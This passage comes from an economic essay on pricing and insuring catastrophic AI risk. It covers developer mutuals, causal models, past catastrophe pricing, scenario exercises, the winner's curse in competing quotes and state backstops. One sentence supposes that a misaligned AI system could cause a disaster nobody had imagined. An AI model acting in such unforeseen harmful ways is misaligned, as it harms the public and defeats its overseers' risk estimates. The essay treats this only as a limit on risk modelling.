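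The greater danger is that the members set the price themselves. If three of the five put the starting risk at 1% and the majority decides, every member pays a premium based on 1%, and the optimists are no more careful than they would be without insurance. Members might also agree to be lenient with one another, since each will have to submit its own projects later, or they might use the mutual to delay a rival.

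Letting the members of a mutual price one another's risks could therefore remove much of the optimism bias if developers, like the homeowners in the radon experiment, underestimate their own risk but judge their rivals' more realistically. If the whole industry underestimates the danger, however, members will vote for prices that are too low.

To guard against a shared error, the mutual could let members inspect one another but have someone else set the price. It could also buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) from companies its members don't own. If those companies thought a 1% estimate was too low, they would charge the mutual more, and it would have to pass the cost on to its members.

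## Can underwriters price an AI catastrophe that has never happened?

An underwriter can price a risk from past claims or from a model of how the loss would happen. Car insurers rely mainly on past claims. They multiply the frequency of claims by their average size, then add something for expenses and profit. For a catastrophe that has never happened, this method gives a frequency of zero, so the premium would cover only expenses and profit.

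Waiting for more data doesn't help much. In the running example, the reference estimate puts the project's risk at 0.5% after the developer's precautions. An insurer would have to watch about 600 such projects end safely before it could reject that figure with 95% confidence, and AI would have changed long before then. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so insurance claims from one generation of models soon become a poor guide to the next. *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Graham Steele*, a speech at a conference on catastrophic cyber risk, describes a similar problem. Insurers have few large incidents to learn from, and they can't protect themselves by spreading their customers across regions and industries because the damage can cross both.

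The remaining option is a causal model, which estimates the chance of a disaster from the chances of the steps leading to it. Suppose a disaster requires an AI model that can plan a devastating attack (a 50% chance), a criminal who gets past its safeguards (20%) and defenders who fail to stop the attack (50%). Multiplying these gives a 5% chance of disaster. If the developer shows that better safeguards halve the criminal's chance of getting past them, the estimate falls to 2.5% and the premium can fall too, even though nobody has ever filed a claim. But underwriters have no record to check the estimate against, and it leaves out any route to disaster that the modeler didn't think of.

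### How insurers priced earlier catastrophes

Trout reviews how insurers priced four kinds of catastrophe, and they did best on nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from reactor owners' premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The official American estimate, from the 1975 Rasmussen Report, was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. If the insurers were right, the official estimate was 50 times too low. With an error that large, the developer in the running example spends nothing on safety.

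The comparison probably makes the insurers look better at judging risk than they were. The study of premiums came out two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have had evidence that the government's experts lacked in 1975. A premium also covers more than expected claims, so inferring risk from it can make an insurer look more pessimistic than it is.

Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of coverage rose more than 275-fold.

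During the COVID-19 pandemic, insurers' results depended on whether they had modeled a pandemic. Life insurers had, and they came through fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some that thought their policies excluded pandemics lost in court. Cyber insurers also paid more claims than they expected, because criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work.

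Cyber insurance has generally been profitable. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year, below the usual target of 40% to 60%. But cyber policies exclude or tightly limit many catastrophic losses, so these profits are weak evidence that insurers could price a real catastrophe. The same is true of nuclear insurers, whose maximum coverage, adjusted for inflation, has barely grown since 1957.

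Trout concludes that insurers do well with dangers they recognize but can't measure, and fail with dangers they never considered. The four cases fit this conclusion, but dangers are easier to classify after the losses have occurred. Insurers in 2000 had heard of terrorism, since a bomb had exploded under the World Trade Center in 1993, but they hadn't imagined an attack on the scale of 2001. AI catastrophe may be similar, since underwriters have heard of it but few have worked out what it would look like.

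### Writing the disaster before pricing it

A developer that overlooks some routes to disaster can arrive at an estimate as low as the optimistic developer's. Suppose the 5% starting risk in the running example consists of ten routes, each with a probability of 0.5%. A developer that has thought of only two will estimate 1%, even though it has judged the probability of both correctly.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for finding the other eight. An agency, which could be a government office, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, saying who acts, in what order and where. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars that 5,000 people then ride. A useful story also includes at least one point where somebody could have prevented the catastrophe.

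The agency sends the story to a separate group of underwriters, who estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do. They also update their figures for disasters that have occurred. The agency combines all the estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts again with a new story. It stops when another round would cost more than the improved estimate is worth.

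The arithmetic is the insurer's usual one. If λ (lambda) is the expected frequency of a kind of event and ξ (xi) its average cost, the expected loss is λξ, and the agency adds up these products. Someone who doesn't go through the exercise notices only a share π of the imagined events, and so misses

*(1 − π)λξ*

For the developer that knows two routes out of ten, π is 0.2 and λξ is $50 billion, so before any spending on safety, its estimate of expected harm is $40 billion below the reference estimate.

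The proof that speculation helps depends heavily on its assumptions. Carpenter and colleagues measure the error against the underwriters' own estimates, which they assume are right on average. They also assume that nobody does better without the exercise. Underestimation then follows almost automatically. Real underwriters might share a bias, and no event would correct it.

Turning a story into a probability is harder. The chance that a terrorist will contaminate those particular subway cars on one February morning is practically zero, so the story has to stand for a whole class of attacks. The classes mustn't overlap, or the agency will count some dangers twice. Vivid detail can also make an event seem more likely, even though each added detail should make it seem less likely.

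The main protection against this is that the people who write the stories don't price them, so a skeptical underwriter can give a terrifying story a tiny probability. But if the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, a single story can push the total high enough for a regulator to halt a project, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The model treats disasters as independent, but they may come in clusters. Published stories could give criminals ideas, and a misaligned AI system might do something that nobody had written about. Some dangers will remain unimagined, and people who have worked through fifty scenarios may become too confident that they've covered everything.

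### A yearly exercise for AI

The US government already runs part of this procedure for terrorism. After insurers withdrew in 2001, Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which shares the largest losses with them. Each year the Treasury describes an attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

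Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose an exercise for AI similar to the one insurers already do for terrorism. Insurers have had to take part in the terrorism exercise since 2017, unless they earn less than $10 million from the relevant kinds of insurance, and at least 90% respond. By one estimate, more than 700 took part that year, compared with 57 firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's. The program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. In one modeled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses came to more than $240 billion.

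At that price, an AI version of the terrorism exercise is easy to justify, but a direct copy would leave out the probability of a disaster, which is the more important number. The Treasury asks insurers mainly how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. In the running example, everyone agrees that the disaster would cost a trillion dollars, so hundreds of insurers confirming that figure would not change the developer's 1% probability estimate. The exercise would help if a developer expected damages of only $200 billion. To correct the probability estimate, the government would also have to ask insurers how likely a disaster is, as *Dark Speculation* recommends.

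Insurers also risk no money when they answer a hypothetical survey question. Carpenter and colleagues value underwriters' judgment partly because underwriters usually have money at stake. Restoring that incentive would require someone to offer an actual policy.

### What insurers were offering in late 2026

In the summer and fall of 2026, many insurers were instead moving to exclude AI risks from coverage. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that they seemed to be preparing exclusions. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes, and most customers hadn't checked theirs.

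Insurers have retreated from AI unevenly. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a divided market in which most insurers' policies don't mention AI, so nobody knows how a dispute over a claim would end. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries more that businesses will put off using AI because they can't insure it.

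Specialists such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are filling the gap, but they mostly serve businesses that use AI, not the developers of frontier models. Trout and colleagues, who want this market to grow, call the new policies early and inconsistent. They think coverage in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the model's supplier. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause claims from thousands of customers at once.

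Developers can buy relatively little coverage. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI couldn't get as much as it might need for potential lawsuits, and says some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Insurers told Trout that if the law required catastrophe coverage of up to a few hundred million dollars, a few of them might offer it for a premium of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Trout expects that nobody would sell coverage much beyond $500 million.

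In the prospectus for its share sale, published in October 2026, Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section on risks at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

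Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a loss far smaller than a catastrophe. Sellers also reports that the company has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit.

The prospectus doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks a disaster is. A company could believe the chance of disaster is one in a million and still truthfully say that no insurer could pay for one.

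### Does a high price mean a high estimate of risk?

Developers should take notice if insurers refuse to cover AI catastrophes because they think them likely. But a refusal isn't evidence of how dangerous the systems are if insurers refuse because they dislike guessing or don't have the money to cover the losses.

The quotes of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout may reflect the chance of an ordinary legal defeat more than the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. They are much higher than the usual price of cyber policies, which is 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum. But an insurer that aims to pay out 40% to 60% of its premiums would expect claims of only about 2.4% to 6% of the maximum. A single large lawsuit could use up a policy of a few hundred million dollars, as Anthropic's settlement shows.

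For the largest risks, most of the price may not depend on the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose an insurer covers $50 billion of the harm in the running example and has to keep about that much available. If its investors want a 5% return for tying up their money, the coverage costs $2.5 billion before counting expected claims. At a probability of 0.5%, those claims add only $0.25 billion.

This extra charge works like a flat tax. The developer spends $2.48 billion on safety with or without it, but its expected total cost rises from $3.48 billion to $5.98 billion, so it turns down more projects. If the insurer instead doubled its estimate of the risk out of caution, the premium would fall faster as safety spending rose, and the developer would spend $2.67 billion on safety.

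Comparing what an insurer charges different developers could help show whether it has a real estimate of their risk. An insurer with such an estimate should charge a careless company more than a careful one, while an insurer that merely dislikes uncertainty or is short of capital would charge them about the same. Nobody has published such a comparison for frontier AI.

The other evidence points mostly to uncertainty and a shortage of capital. EconoFact cites a lack of reliable data as one reason insurers hesitate to cover large AI losses. An executive quoted by Carrier Management (2026) said of catastrophic cyber risk that the industry "doesn’t have the balance sheet to take that on." It is hard to argue that the danger to O'Hare Airport grew 275-fold in September 2001. Some of the increase in its insurance price corrected an earlier price that had been far too low, and some reflected the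 losses insurers had just suffered.

If insurance were mandatory, an insurer's refusal to cover a project would stop it, whatever the reason. If the insurer refused because it lacked data, the developer could run more tests and share the results. If it refused because it lacked capital, no evidence of safety would change its decision, and even a perfectly safe project would stop.

### The lowest of five quotes

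If several insurers are willing to sell, the winner's curse returns, because the developer will choose the cheapest quote.

The size of this effect depends on how widely the quotes vary. Suppose five insurers estimate the risk independently. None leans high or low on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate three times too high is as likely as one three times too low. One standard deviation is a factor of *e*, which means that roughly two thirds of the estimates fall between 37% and 272% of the reference estimate. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the middle, so the typical winning quote is

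*e*⁻¹·¹⁶ ≈ 0.31

or 31% of the reference estimate. More competition makes it worse.

| Insurers quoting | Typical lowest quote, as a share of the reference estimate | Starting risk it implies when the reference estimate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 57% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 43% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 31% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 21% | 1.1% |

With ten insurers competing, the developer pays a premium that reflects almost exactly the 1% risk it originally estimated, even though no insurer is biased. With five insurers and $50 billion of coverage, it spends $2.33 billion on safety, compared with $2.30 billion if it were uninsured and $2.48 billion if the coverage were priced correctly. Competition therefore removes most of the benefit of the outside estimate.

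Experienced insurers know about this problem. If all five multiplied their estimates by 3.2 to allow for it, the typical winning quote would be right. But if only four do, the fifth wins about 55% of the contracts, and the typical winning quote drops to about 65% of the reference estimate. Trout expects some underpricing in a new market, because insurers will cut prices to gain customers and collect data.

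Insurers that charge too little eventually lose money, but when disasters are rare, they can look more efficient than their cautious rivals for years. Trout recommends requiring insurers to hold high financial strength ratings, which would at least exclude those with little to lose.

The effect is smaller when insurers disagree less. If one standard deviation is a factor of two, the lowest of five quotes is typically 45% of the reference estimate. But insurers, like assessors, may agree only because they make the same errors.

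### One insurer, a pool, a published price or the state

The remedies differ in how they use the five estimates. The table assumes insurance covers the full trillion dollars, so the premium alone determines how much care the developer takes. The last column shows how far total cost exceeds its minimum of $4.91 billion on average, in billions of dollars.

| Who sets the price | Typical price, as a share of the reference price | Average excess cost |
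|---|---|---|
| The developer, using its own 1% | 20% | 2.39 |
| The lowest of five insurers | 31% | 1.91 |
| One insurer, chosen in advance | 100% | 0.65 |
| The lowest of five that all allow for the trap | 100% | 0.27 |
| A pool that uses the geometric mean of five estimates | 100% | 0.11 |

The single insurer that Trout prefers would remove the bias but use only one of the five estimates, whereas a pool would use all five. In a joint underwriting association, the arrangement behind American Nuclear Insurers, companies cover a risk together and share the losses. Trout suggests that governments threaten to impose such an association if AI developers don't form a mutual, and expects the association to charge substantially higher premiums. If half the variance in the members' errors is common to all of them, the pool's average excess cost rises from 0.11 to 0.35, which is still well below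 a single insurer's.

Published prices would preserve more competition. An independent body would estimate the expected loss for each kind of system, and insurers would compete on service and expenses. Trout and colleagues want such a body to create a rating schedule for AI agents, modeled on those for fire protection, using safety test results in place of the missing claims data. If a published figure halved the spread of insurers' estimates on the logarithmic scale, the typical lowest of five quotes would rise from 31% to 56% of the reference estimate. A rule against charging less than the published figure would remove the rest of the bias if the figure was right. Pricing would then depend on that one body, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby it.

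None of these arrangements raises enough money to cover a trillion-dollar harm, so proposals for the largest risks usually turn to the state. The terrorism insurance program is a poor model because the government charges no advance fee based on how dangerous a particular customer is. Insurers pay a deductible, the government pays most of the remaining losses above a threshold, and the Treasury often has to recover its money afterward through surcharges on commercial insurance customers generally.

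The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues in a comment to the Treasury, *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), that the program is also a poor fit for cyber risk. Congress designed it to revive coverage that insurers had stopped selling, but insurers still sell cyber policies. They worry that many customers will claim at once. Most cyber incidents also don't count as terrorism, and neither would an accident with an AI system.

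Suppose that, in the running example, the state covered the $950 billion above a private policy of $50 billion. If it did so for free and released the developer from that liability, this would have the same effect as capping liability at $50 billion, and the developer would spend only $0.92 billion on safety. If the state charged the developer 95% of the expected harm, calculated from the reference estimate, the developer would spend the right amount, $3.91 billion. Trout compares a well-designed backstop to a Pigouvian tax, and in this example the backstop is a Pigouvian tax combined with a promise to compensate victims.

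The state would still need an estimate. It could use the private insurer's and charge 19 times the premium for 19 times the coverage. That estimate would come from people with money at stake, but if the private premium were the lowest of five quotes, the state's charge would also be 31% of what it should be, and the developer would spend $2.75 billion. Real disasters also vary in size, so the state's share would be less likely to pay out than the private one, and multiplying the premium by 19 would overcharge the developer. A pool's price would be a better starting point, and Trout suggests that prediction markets might eventually help.

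Governments also find it hard to keep premiums in line with risk. For decades the federal flood insurance program charged many American homeowners less than the risk to their houses justified, and it owes the Treasury more than $20 billion even after Congress canceled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. Because floods happen every year, the program can use records of past losses to identify premiums that are too low. Without such records, a premium for an AI catastrophe could be five times too low for a generation and nobody could prove it.
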